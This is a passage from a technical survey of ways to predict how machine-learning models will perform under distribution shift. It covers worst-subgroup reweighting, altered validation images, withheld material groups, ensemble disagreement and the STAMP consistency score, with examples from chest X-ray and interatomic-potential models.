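Suppose a held-out set has ten groups of equal size, and the model is wrong on 5% of cases in nine of them and 55% in the tenth. The model's average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. For the worst fifth of the data, α = 0.2 and the best threshold is η = 5%. Only the tenth group's error exceeds η, by 50 percentage points, so W_α = 5% + (0.1 × 50%)/0.2 = 30%. The worst fifth is the tenth group plus one of the others, and their average error is also 30%.

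The evaluator can also start from the highest acceptable error and solve for α. In this example, W_α = 5% + 5%/α when α is at least 0.1. If the highest acceptable error is 20%, then α = 1/3, so the model is acceptable for every mix of these groups that makes up at least a third of the data.

Without information about the groups, the evaluator would know only that no case becomes more than five times as common, so the error is at most 5 × 10% = 50%. The 30% limit holds only if the shift changes how common the groups are, but not the cases within each group or their correct answers. If the evaluator defines Z so finely that every case is its own group, the limit returns to 50%.

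The evaluator observes individual losses but not μ(Z), so Li, Namkoong and Xia train a second model on part of the held-out data to predict the loss from Z. They apply it to the rest, find the share of cases with the highest predicted loss, and correct for the second model's errors. Evaluating small subgroups requires a lot of data, since the worst 5% of 1,000 cases is only 50.

A test of the method compared four classifiers of satellite images, using held-out images from 2002–2013. Their accuracy was similar, between 59% and 61%. A DenseNet trained with IRM had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, had the lowest worst-case loss. On images from 2016–2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 31% to 33%.

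The method therefore distinguished models that held-out accuracy could not. But this was a single choice among four models, which a random pick would have gotten right a quarter of the time. Li, Namkoong and Xia had also included the CLIP model because earlier work had found it robust.

### Choosing which variables can shift

Letting every variable shift can produce an unrealistic worst case. For example, a hospital may order more blood tests without having older patients. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator name mutable variables, whose distribution may change, and immutable variables, whose distribution must stay the same. Their method then finds the worst subgroup of a given size that has the same distribution of immutable variables as the full dataset.

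Subbaswamy and colleagues applied this to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients at hospital A and 23% at hospital B. The researchers held demographics and disease status fixed, let test orders vary, and looked for the subgroups at hospital A on which the model performed worst. The subgroup with hospital B's ordering rate of 23% contained 39% of the patients. The model's estimated accuracy on this subgroup roughly matched its actual accuracy at hospital B.

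This is unusually direct evidence that a reweighted dataset can imitate another hospital. However, the reweighting required knowing hospital B's ordering rate, and the two hospitals had similar patients and belonged to the same network, so the assumption about which variables would shift was close to the truth. An evaluator without such information could still learn where to avoid using the model. It did worse in subgroups where doctors' test orders were less closely tied to sepsis, so it would probably be less accurate at a hospital that tests patients widely.

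### Altering held-out inputs

Blurring a photograph or adding artificial snow produces an unfamiliar input with a known label. This is harder for an interatomic potential. Moving the atoms changes the correct energy and forces, so each altered molecule needs a new DFT calculation unless it has only been rotated.

Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, built a validation set from a single source domain using 76 kinds of image alteration in ten groups. They made ten copies of each held-out image, each with a random alteration from a different group. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, models chosen by their accuracy on these copies reached more than 98% of the target accuracy of models chosen with target data. Their target accuracy was also 15.4% higher, in relative terms, than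 that of models chosen by accuracy on unaltered images.

The gain from using altered images was only 1.6% for choosing a learning rate, perhaps because unaltered images are already enough to tell whether a learning rate works. The gain was largest for comparing methods designed to handle shifts, where accuracy on unaltered images had a weak negative relationship with target accuracy.

A model will look more robust than it is if it is validated on the same alterations it trained on. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore recommend training with half of the groups of alterations, validating with the other half, and then swapping the halves. The final model can train with all the groups.

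Only some types of artificial shift predict natural ones. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares how models that label every pixel of a street scene perform on altered images and on photographs taken in bad weather or at night.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
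| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so an evaluator can't choose alterations by name or appearance alone. These correlations don't control for performance on ordinary images, which could raise scores on both the altered images and the real fog images.

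*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) makes that adjustment by using effective robustness, the accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. Some artificial shifts predicted robustness to natural shifts better than others, but none correlated highly with all the natural shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise finds that some sets of alterations are much more predictive than others.

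In *CNS-Bench* (2025), the ranking of image classifiers could also change with the strength of a single alteration, such as a change in contrast. An average over all strengths hides this, and an evaluator with only source data doesn't know which strength resembles the target.

### Many withheld groups are not really new

A group can be missing from the training data and still be easy to predict from the rest. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests on three materials databases. In each test they withheld all materials with a certain element, with elements from a certain part of the periodic table, or with a certain crystal symmetry. They then predicted the withheld materials' formation energies and measured the fit by R².

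In one database, a neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the withheld elements, compared with 68% for XGBoost, a simpler model made of decision trees. ALIGNN also exceeded 0.95 for every withheld space group (a type of crystal symmetry). A slight distortion can move a crystal into a different space group, so the training set still contained very similar structures.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues checked whether withheld materials were new to a model by reducing its representation of each material to two dimensions and measuring the density of training data there. In one test, which earlier work had used as evidence of generalisation, they withheld all materials with five or more elements. About 92% of these materials fell in regions that the training data covered. When they withheld materials containing any element from the fifth period of the periodic table, the share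 was 93%.

Zeni and colleagues found that two-dimensional plots can make data look better covered than they are, so these percentages are rough. But the density did separate easy cases from hard ones. When Li, Rubungo and colleagues withheld oxygen compounds from training, the R² of predictions was near 0 for the 87% of those compounds that fell outside the covered regions and above 0.9 for the rest.

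The models failed mainly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, and its error on them rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million structures, while its error on ordinary held-out data fell. A random forest had the largest ordinary held-out error of the five models in one database, but was the best or second best on all three elements. Withholding a group that is truly different can therefore reveal failures that ordinary held-out accuracy misses.

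Whether a group is new also depends on how the model represents its inputs. Most of the models represented each element by properties such as electronegativity, which let them relate a withheld element to similar ones. A language model given text descriptions of the crystals did worst on most withheld elements, despite good held-out accuracy. *Evaluating the limits of the physics learned by a machine learning model*, a related conference talk by Dale, Li and colleagues, reports that graph networks trained without one or more elements did not generalise to materials containing them. The abstract doesn't name the elements, so they may be the difficult ones.

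### Variation that the data do not contain

A split can reveal only failures that come from variation already in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department records, which can't show how a model would perform in intensive care because some events there never happen in an emergency department. Reweighting can make a rare kind of patient common only if the data already include that kind.

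Some useful splits are easy to overlook. A developer with only Mount Sinai data could have withheld the emergency department, which had different scanners and inverted images, to test whether a model trained on the wards still worked there. But both departments used the same loose standard for labelling pneumonia, so this test could not have revealed errors caused by another hospital's stricter standard.

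A chemist could run a similar test on the 300 K snapshots of 3BPA by withholding those with the highest energies and checking how quickly the force error rises. But even the highest-energy snapshots include few or none of the shapes that the molecule reaches at 1,200 K.

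## Does disagreement between models trained on the same data signal failure?

When models trained on the same data disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and be wrong because they share an error. Measuring disagreement in such a group, called an ensemble, requires no labels, so an evaluator can look for failures on inputs whose correct answers are unknown.

### How an ensemble measures disagreement

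A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks, called members, that learn the same task from the same data. Something has to vary between them, or training would produce the same network each time. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, compared four ways to do this with potentials for carbon:

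- Random initialisation: each network starts training from different random weights.
- Bootstrap: each network trains on a random resample of the training set, in which some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.
- Dropout: one network makes many predictions, each with a different random 10% of its nodes switched off.
- Snapshots: the developer saves copies of one network every 100 passes through the data, once the training loss has levelled off.

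Each ensemble had 100 members. If S members predict y₁ to y_S for the same input and their mean is μ, the spread σ is their standard deviation:

σ² = (1/(S − 1)) Σ (y_s − μ)².

For classifiers, a common measure is the share of inputs to which two members assign different classes.

Training pushes every model in an ensemble towards the same answers at the training inputs. The models also tend to agree near those inputs, because a network's output usually changes smoothly. Farther away, the training loss doesn't penalise differences between them. For example, suppose each model is a straight line, and training fixes its height at x = 0 and x = 1 with independent random errors of standard deviation 0.1. The standard deviation of the models' predictions at x is then 0.1 × √((1 − x)² + x²), which is 0.07 at x = 0.5 and 0.64 at x = 5.

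Real networks trained on the same data can differ a lot on unfamiliar inputs. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five image networks that differed only in their random seeds. All five had held-out accuracy between 74.25% and 74.46%. The researchers then used each network to flag unfamiliar images, with a cutoff that accepted 95% of ordinary ones. With one flagging method, the share of unfamiliar images that the networks failed to flag ranged from 46.58% to 84.70%.

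### Five models that agree on the wrong answer

The spread measures only part of the error. If the correct answer is t, the members' average squared error is

(1/S) Σ (y_s − t)² = (1/S) Σ (y_s − μ)² + (μ − t)².

The first term on the right is the variance of the members' predictions, and the second is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging those predictions.

Suppose five ensemble members predict 1.90, 1.95, 2.00, 2.05 and 2.10, and the correct answer is 0. Their mean is 2, their variance is 0.005 and the squared bias is 4. The average squared error is 4.005, so the disagreement accounts for about 0.1% of it. If the correct answer were 2, the five predictions and their spread would be the same, but the average squared error would be 0.005. These two cases are the two worlds from the earlier example, with members that all continue the line y = x.

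A large spread in the models' predictions is more informative than a small one. The models' average squared error can't be smaller than the variance of their predictions, but it can be larger by any amount. If two classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs, at least one of them is wrong on each of those inputs, so their average error rate is at least 10%. If they never disagree, their error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

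Models trained on the same data may share a bias because they extrapolate in the same way or learned the same shortcut. They may also be unable to represent the correct function. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main source of uncertainty for many potentials is now misspecification, meaning that no choice of parameters matches all the training data exactly. Bayesian inference, the most common formal method for estimating uncertainty, does not account for it. Unlike a wrong extrapolation, misspecification leaves evidence in the training data, because some training error remains however well the developer fits the model.

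### Making inputs when none exist

An evaluator has to choose inputs on which to measure disagreement. Held-out source data is labeled, so the evaluator can measure error directly and has little need to use disagreement as a substitute. To learn about a new setting, the evaluator needs inputs that resemble it.

For interatomic potentials, a simulation can supply configurations on which to compare models. In *Predicting the Thermal Behavior of Semiconductor Defects with Equivariant Neural Networks* (2025), researchers trained three potentials on defects in gallium arsenide and ran a 5-picosecond simulation at 500 K. In each of two rounds, they selected the configurations in which the largest spread in the forces exceeded 0.01 eV/Å, added them to the training set and retrained. This needs DFT only for the selected configurations.

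The potential drives such a simulation, so its errors affect which inputs the evaluator sees. If the potential overestimates the energy barrier between two shapes of a molecule, the simulation may never reach the second shape. The evaluator can avoid this by changing the structure directly, for example by stretching a bond or compressing a crystal.

A more efficient option is to search for structures on which the members disagree. *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks* (2021) describes a search that starts from a known geometry. It calculates how moving each atom would change the spread in predictions, moves the atoms to increase that spread, and repeats until it reaches a local maximum. The search also accounts for how likely each geometry is at a given temperature, since otherwise it could end at an arrangement that would never occur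 in practice. The researchers then label the geometries it finds and retrain the ensemble. This improved predictions of the energy barrier for nitrogen inversion, in which a molecule turns inside out like an umbrella, and made simulations more stable.

The search finds places where the members disagree, so it would miss the case where the five members all predict about 2. It also doesn't give an error rate for the target, because it selects unusual inputs by design.

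### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Training and running many networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to get a similar signal from a single network. Madras and colleagues' method, local ensembles, uses small changes to a trained model's weights that barely affect the training loss. If such a change alters the prediction for a new input, the training data don't determine that prediction.

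The method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are directions in which the loss hardly changes. If U is the matrix of these directions and g(x) is the gradient of the prediction at x with respect to the weights, the score is

E(x) = ‖Uᵀg(x)‖.

For small random changes along these directions, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction.

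Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ equals x₂ in every training example. The training loss then depends only on w₁ + w₂, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change it. The score is |x₁ − x₂|/√2, which is 0 for the input (1, 1) and 0.71 for (1, 0). It is also 0 for (100, 100), which a coverage measure would flag as far from the training data. The prediction there is safe if the true relationship is linear, but the score doesn't measure whether it is.

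On four small datasets, the score's correlation with the spread of 20 separately trained networks was between 0.50 and 0.87. In a harder test, Madras and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to train networks to predict one attribute, such as whether the person is male, from images in which it always matched another, such as wearing eyeglasses. On images where the attributes didn't match, the networks were wrong 90% to 98% of the time. The score's AUC for identifying these images was 0.770 for one pair of attributes but 0.454 for another, slightly worse than guessing. A second version of the score, based on the prediction's gradient, reached only 0.364 on the pair where the first did best.

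Shallow ensembles, the subject of *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles* (2024), share every layer except the last. Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, gave a potential 64 output layers and trained them with the loss

½[Δ²/σ² + ln(2πσ²)],

where Δ is the error of the mean prediction and σ is the spread. For a given error, this loss is smallest when σ equals the size of the error, so training pushes the two to match on the training data.

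Their model learned from molecules with up to nine carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine atoms, plus hydrogen. The variance of its energy predictions was 0.09 for carbon tetrafluoride and 62 for carbon tetrachloride, which contains chlorine, an element missing from the training data. For chain molecules called alkanes, the variance was 0.08 with eight carbon atoms and 0.66 with 18. But it fell from 0.82 at 13 carbon atoms to 0.45 at 15, so it didn't rise steadily with length. These comparisons show that the variance can identify new kinds of molecule, but they don't show that it matches the size of the error.

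The output layers of a shallow ensemble all use the same embedding. If the shared layers discard a feature that matters in the new setting, no output layer can use it, so the members may agree. Even so, *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) reports that disagreement between such output layers generally correlated well with force errors, although a very small number of predictions had extreme errors in every model.

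*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) finds that one image model's embedding can be used to predict disagreement among other models. This still worked under distribution shift, though better on some datasets than others.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

The disagreement between two classifiers can estimate their error rate when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks on the same data with different random seeds. On new images from that distribution, the networks' error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the share of images on which they disagreed.

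Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. Roughly, this means that when 80% of the members vote for a class, that class is correct 80% of the time. Suppose 80% of members vote for pneumonia on each of 100 X-rays and 20% against. The chance that two random members disagree is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 32%. If 80 of the patients have pneumonia, a random member is wrong on 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8 = 32 of them, so the error rate is also 32%. If only 50 have pneumonia, the ensemble is miscalibrated, and the error rate is 50% while the disagreement rate is still 32%.

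An evaluator can check calibration on held-out source data, but the theorem requires it on the target data. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this makes the argument circular, because checking calibration on the target requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on a dataset that also includes downsized ImageNet photographs. Calibration was worse on the new dataset, and on both datasets it worsened as disagreement increased.

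Disagreement can still help predict error when the theorem doesn't apply. On PACS, a dataset with four styles of image, Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement between pretrained networks roughly matched their error on nine of the 12 shifts from one style to another. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues found that agreement ranked models well on two shifted datasets where calibration was poor. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.979 on the dataset with the worse calibration and 0.926 on the other.

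### Agreement on the line

An evaluator needs labelled target data to draw the accuracy line of Miller and colleagues. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (*Agreement-on-the-Line*, 2022) showed how to estimate the line from unlabelled target inputs. They measured how often pairs of neural networks agree on source data and on target data, and plotted one rate against the other. When the accuracies lay close to a line, the agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and offset.

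For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the accuracy line had slope 0.834 and offset −0.228, and the agreement line had slope 0.870 and offset −0.239. A network with 95% source accuracy has a probit-transformed accuracy of 1.645. The agreement line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, or 88.3% accuracy on the foggy photographs, compared with 87.4% from the accuracy line. On datasets where agreement lay on a line, the method's average error was at most two percentage points.

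On the Camelyon17 tissue images, neither accuracy nor agreement lay close to a line (R² of 0.263 and 0.226). Baek and colleagues therefore suggest using agreement to check, without labels, whether source accuracy is a good guide for choosing a model. The slopes and offsets matched only for neural networks, not for methods such as random forests.

Later work found exceptions to this check. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) studied simpler models and found a clear line for disagreement on Camelyon17 but not for error. Disagreement doesn't depend on the labels, so a change in the correct answers can affect error but not disagreement. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that when developers fine-tune copies of a large pretrained model, some ways of varying the copies don't create enough diversity on the target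 for the two lines to match. Starting each copy with a different random output layer worked best.

### Overconfidence in extrapolation

All these methods assume that disagreement increases with error on unfamiliar inputs. *LTAU-FF* compares the force errors of ten potentials with how much their predictions disagree on the 3BPA benchmark. It also proposes an estimate that needs less compute. This method records each training atom's errors throughout training, then averages the errors of the ten training atoms whose embeddings are most similar to the new atom's.

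In the table, overconfidence is the gap between a method's stated confidence level and the smaller share of errors that fall within its implied range, averaged over all confidence levels. If the 90% ranges contain only 60% of the errors, the gap at that level is 30 percentage points. The average is 0 for a method with no shortfall and 0.5 for one whose ranges never contain the error.

| Test data | Ensemble: rank correlation with error | Ensemble: overconfidence | LTAU-FF: rank correlation with error | LTAU-FF: overconfidence |
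|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 600 K | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 1,200 K | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

The ensemble ranked the atoms by error almost as well at 1,200 K as at 300 K, but at every temperature it greatly understated the errors. A chemist could have discovered this overconfidence with held-out data from 300 K. LTAU-FF was much better calibrated at 300 K, so the same data would have given little warning that it would be slightly more overconfident than the ensemble at 1,200 K.

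Ensemble spread does not always rank errors this well, even without a shift. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested an ensemble of four general-purpose potentials on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between spread and energy error was only 0.229. When they labelled the half of the molecules with the larger spread unreliable and the rest reliable, 57.6% of the labels were correct. Labelling every molecule reliable would have been correct for 60%, but this baseline is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because labelling a random half unreliable would have been correct for only 50%. The higher correlations on 3BPA come from the forces on atoms in one molecule, and ranking the energy errors of millions of different molecules may be harder.

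The spread can shrink as the error grows when a model is far enough from its training data. Kurniawan and colleagues trained their ensembles on diamond, graphite and graphene, then stretched and compressed the crystals and compared the predicted energies with DFT. As the potentials began to extrapolate, the spread rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept rising. This happened with all four types of ensemble. SchNet, a different network design, was also overconfident, and its spread plateaued in some cases. For diamond, most of the DFT energies were more than one standard deviation from the mean prediction.

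It isn't clear why the members' predictions converge for highly compressed graphene. Each node's output is bounded in these networks, so Kurniawan and colleagues checked whether the outputs had reached their limits. They had, but many had also reached them near the normal spacing, where the predictions were good. Another possibility is that the members drift towards a constant prediction, as Kang and colleagues observed in unrelated networks. The best constant depends on the training labels, which the members share, so members that drift towards it would also converge on one another.

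Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023), in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, found that the spread of an ensemble's predictions was generally overconfident and gave little indication of the size of the errors. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes difficulties with tungsten datasets that mix simple and complex structures. With one cutoff for the whole dataset, the ensemble classified only 0.265% of the test atoms as out-of-distribution.

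### Making the members disagree more

Varying the ensemble members more can reduce overconfidence. When Kurniawan and colleagues switched off more nodes in the dropout ensemble, the spread increased for stretched diamond but hardly changed for compressed diamond. With 80% of the nodes switched off, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

A more direct approach, used by Rosenfeld and Garg, is to train a second classifier to agree with the model on source inputs but disagree with it on target inputs. *ODD* (2025) points out that these goals conflict when some target inputs resemble source inputs, and reduces the conflict by giving less weight to disagreement on those target inputs.

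Error limits based on this approach can still fail. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) compares three ways of training the second classifier. On a new collection of CIFAR-10 photographs, the model's error was 9.3%, and all three limits were correctly higher. When the researchers altered half the photographs to mislead the method, the error rose to 35.7%, above all three limits (15.4%, 20.2% and 28.5%). The method also needs target inputs, which an evaluator with only source data would have to generate.

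For misspecified potentials, Perez and colleagues widen the range of parameters to account for training error that no single choice of parameters can remove. For tungsten, the resulting ranges contained the errors for material properties outside the training data. Such ranges can also be too wide, as they were when *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applied the method to the output layer of a flexible potential. The paper narrowed them using experimental measurements of properties such as stiffness, which an evaluator with only the training set wouldn't have.

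### When agreement is evidence of a correct answer

Agreement between models is good evidence that they are right if they would probably disagree when wrong. Suppose five classifiers choose between two classes, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five are right on 32.8% of inputs and all five are wrong on 0.03%, so a unanimous answer is correct 99.9% of the time.

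If a shared shortcut makes all five wrong on 10% of the inputs, and their errors on the rest are independent as before, a unanimous answer is correct only 75% of the time. With ten members the figure falls to 49%, because independent errors make unanimous correct answers rarer, while the shortcut still makes every member wrong on the same 10% of inputs. Adding members trained in the same way therefore doesn't make unanimous answers more reliable.

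Members from different developers can share errors too. *Wrong Together* (2026) finds that when language models simulate how people in different countries answer questions, 58% of the variance in the models' errors is shared. Most of this shared error is the same in every country, so it cancels out in comparisons between two countries. This may explain why disagreement identified wrong comparisons well, with an AUC of 0.87, while its AUC for identifying wrong estimates of the answers themselves was 0.16 lower. Using only one model from each family gave almost the same AUC for comparisons, 0.88.

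An evaluator can test for shared errors by withholding a group of source examples, training the ensemble on the rest, and counting how often the members agree on a wrong answer for the withheld group. A chemist could do this with the highest-energy snapshots of 3BPA. If the members are often wrong together, their agreement at 1,200 K is weak evidence that they are right. If they aren't, their agreement is better evidence for shapes that differ from the training data in a similar way. The test can't detect errors that come from the labels. Every classifier trained at Mount Sinai learns the hospital's loose standard for pneumonia, so the members could all find pneumonia in an X-ray that another hospital would label healthy.

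## Do consistent outputs on related training examples predict robustness?

Consistent outputs on related examples can help rank models by robustness, but only if the evaluator also checks that the outputs differ between unrelated examples. A diagnosis shouldn't depend on a patient's posture or a scanner's settings. If these change a model's answer at one hospital, the model may make errors at another where they differ. Training sets often contain pairs that can test this, such as two X-rays of the same patient.

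### Ignoring what doesn't matter

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the requirement formally. Let Z be a feature that shouldn't affect the answer, and let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. For example, a model that judges whether a restaurant review is positive should give the same answer if someone replaces "Mexican" with "Indian" in the text.

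Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for shifts that change how Z is associated with the correct answer but not the causal relationships. When the label causes the input, as a disease causes changes in an X-ray, the invariant model with the lowest source loss also has the lowest target loss of any invariant model. When the input causes the label, the guarantee needs further conditions. It also assumes that each answer is as common in the target setting as in the source, but pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH were very different. The theorem doesn't compare models that are invariant to different degrees, so only experiments can show whether more consistent models are usually more robust.

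### Consistency on altered copies

An evaluator can make related inputs by altering existing ones. In 2022, Ng and colleagues introduced neighbourhood invariance, which measures how often a model predicts the same class for altered copies of an input. If the model gives eight of ten altered copies of a photograph the same class, the photograph's score is 0.8. The measure needs no labels, but it isn't source-only because Ng and colleagues averaged the scores over target inputs. It is one of the ten estimators that Yu and colleagues tested in ODP-Bench.

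A model can also be consistent because it is equally unsure about every copy. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) therefore uses a score that includes the model's confidence. If the model predicts the same class for an image and its altered copy, with confidences p and p′, the score is √(p·p′). Otherwise it is 0. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 in the same class give a score of 0.79.

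Deng and colleagues rotated test images and compared this score with the accuracy of 150 ImageNet models. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.93 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and three shifted sets. They also measured consistency alone, using a standard distance between the class probabilities for the original and rotated images, where a smaller distance means more consistency. This distance correlated with accuracy at −0.86 on the ordinary photographs but only between −0.30 and 0.13 on the shifted sets, so it was a poor guide under distribution shift. Like neighbourhood invariance, both measures used images from each test set.

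Including confidence leaves another problem. A model that answers "dog" to every image with 99% confidence gets a nearly perfect score.

The evaluator also has to choose alterations that don't change the correct answer. *TriScore* (2026), which uses consistency under flips and crops to flag unfamiliar images, warns that these alterations aren't safe for digits, readable text or classes defined by orientation. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) describes a less obvious difficulty with wildlife photographs, where the background differs between camera locations but also shows the habitat, which helps identify the animal. The paper found that training with generic alterations worked poorly at new locations because the alterations didn't vary the features that differ between locations. Randomising all of those features also worked poorly, since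 it removed useful ones. A consistency test could likewise penalise a model for using helpful information.

### How STAMP works

Researchers can use related real images instead of inventing alterations. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) group such images, for example several photographs of one person wearing glasses, and penalise a model during training when its predictions vary within a group. For a simplified model, they prove that a strong enough penalty protects against arbitrarily large shifts in irrelevant features, provided that these features vary within the groups.

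STAMP, the proxy that Mahbub and Biswas propose, uses related pairs to score a model after training. Its formula is

S = 1 − SV/AV,

where SV is the average squared distance between the model's outputs on related pairs, and AV is the same average for random pairs. For X-rays, a related pair is two images of one patient, taken at most three visits apart. For ImageNet, it is two photographs of the same class. The evaluator therefore needs patient identities or class labels, but no target data, retraining or access to the weights. With 2,000 pairs of each kind, scoring a model takes about 12 seconds on one graphics processor.

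Suppose a model gives the probabilities of two diseases for two X-rays from each of two patients.

| X-ray | Pneumonia | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, first visit | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Patient A, second visit | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Patient B, first visit | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Patient B, second visit | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The squared distance between patient A's outputs is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and for patient B it is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, so SV, the mean of the two, is 0.035. If the random pairs are the two first visits and the two second visits, their squared distances are 0.61 and 0.20, so AV, their mean, is 0.405. The score is 1 − 0.035/0.405 = 0.91. ResNet-18, one of the real X-ray models, had an SV of 0.00500 and an AV of 0.02238, so its score was 0.78.

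When the two images in a related pair are independent draws from one class, S estimates the share of output variance that lies between classes. Mahbub and Biswas acknowledge that this result doesn't cover two X-rays of one patient, which aren't independent.

The score is meaningless for a model that always gives the same output, because SV and AV are then both zero. Mahbub and Biswas add a tiny constant to AV to avoid dividing by zero, so the model would get a perfect score of 1. Evaluators have to exclude such models separately.

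### Results on chest X-rays

Mahbub and Biswas tested 44 chest X-ray models. They fully trained 31 on the NIH collection, and most of the others were pretrained networks with a new output layer. The table shows how well STAMP ranked the models by their AUC on each target set, averaged over the diseases in that set. It also shows how well AUC on held-out NIH images ranked them.

| Target set | Rank correlation, STAMP | Rank correlation, held-out NIH AUC |
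|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA (pneumonia only) | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

STAMP ranks the models well on three of the four sets, but the held-out AUC ranks them slightly better on average. Mahbub and Biswas emphasise that STAMP beats two estimators that use unlabelled target data, ATC (0.380) and agreement-on-the-line (0.320), but the held-out AUC beats both by a wider margin.

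STAMP could still be useful alongside the held-out AUC. Its partial correlation with performance on VinDr-CXR, controlling for the held-out AUC, was 0.545. The held-out AUC alone accounts for 74% of the variation in the models' ranks on VinDr-CXR, and adding STAMP raises this to 82%. Mahbub and Biswas don't give partial correlations for the other three sets. They report that STAMP predicted which models would do better than expected from their held-out AUC, but the correlations for VinDr-CXR, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR differ between the main text (0.41 to 0.51) and the appendix (0.66 to 0.75).

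Each half of the formula did much worse on its own. On 40 of the models, STAMP's correlation with performance on VinDr-CXR was 0.89. Ranking the models by AV alone gave 0.64, and ranking them by how little their outputs changed between X-rays of one patient gave −0.19. The most consistent models were therefore not the most robust, which matches what Deng and colleagues found with a plain distance.

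### Are the X-ray pairs really related?

The patient may have become ill or recovered between two X-rays, and a good model should then change its answer. About a quarter of the 13,302 eligible pairs have different disease labels. Mahbub and Biswas include these pairs because the NIH labels are unreliable, but some of the changes must be real, and STAMP penalises a model for detecting them.

The paper says that using all same-patient pairs improved the correlations by 0.110 to 0.186 compared with using only pairs with matching labels. Its table doesn't support this. Each figure in it is a model's score on artificially altered images minus its score on same-patient pairs, not a correlation.

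In another check, they expected outputs to differ least between altered copies of an image, more between two X-rays of one patient, still more if the patient's label had changed, and most between different patients. Only 13 of 35 models followed this order. In many of the others, outputs for two X-rays of one patient differed less when the label had changed than when it hadn't.

Altered copies of source images may work as well as repeated X-rays. With rotated copies, the formula reached a correlation of 0.860 on VinDr-CXR and averaged 0.709 over the four sets, but this test covered only the 31 fully trained models. The results aren't directly comparable with those for all 44 models, because a pool that includes weaker models is easier to rank. On the same 31 models, STAMP's correlation was 0.820. A hospital with only one X-ray per patient could therefore try rotated copies.

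### Results on ImageNet

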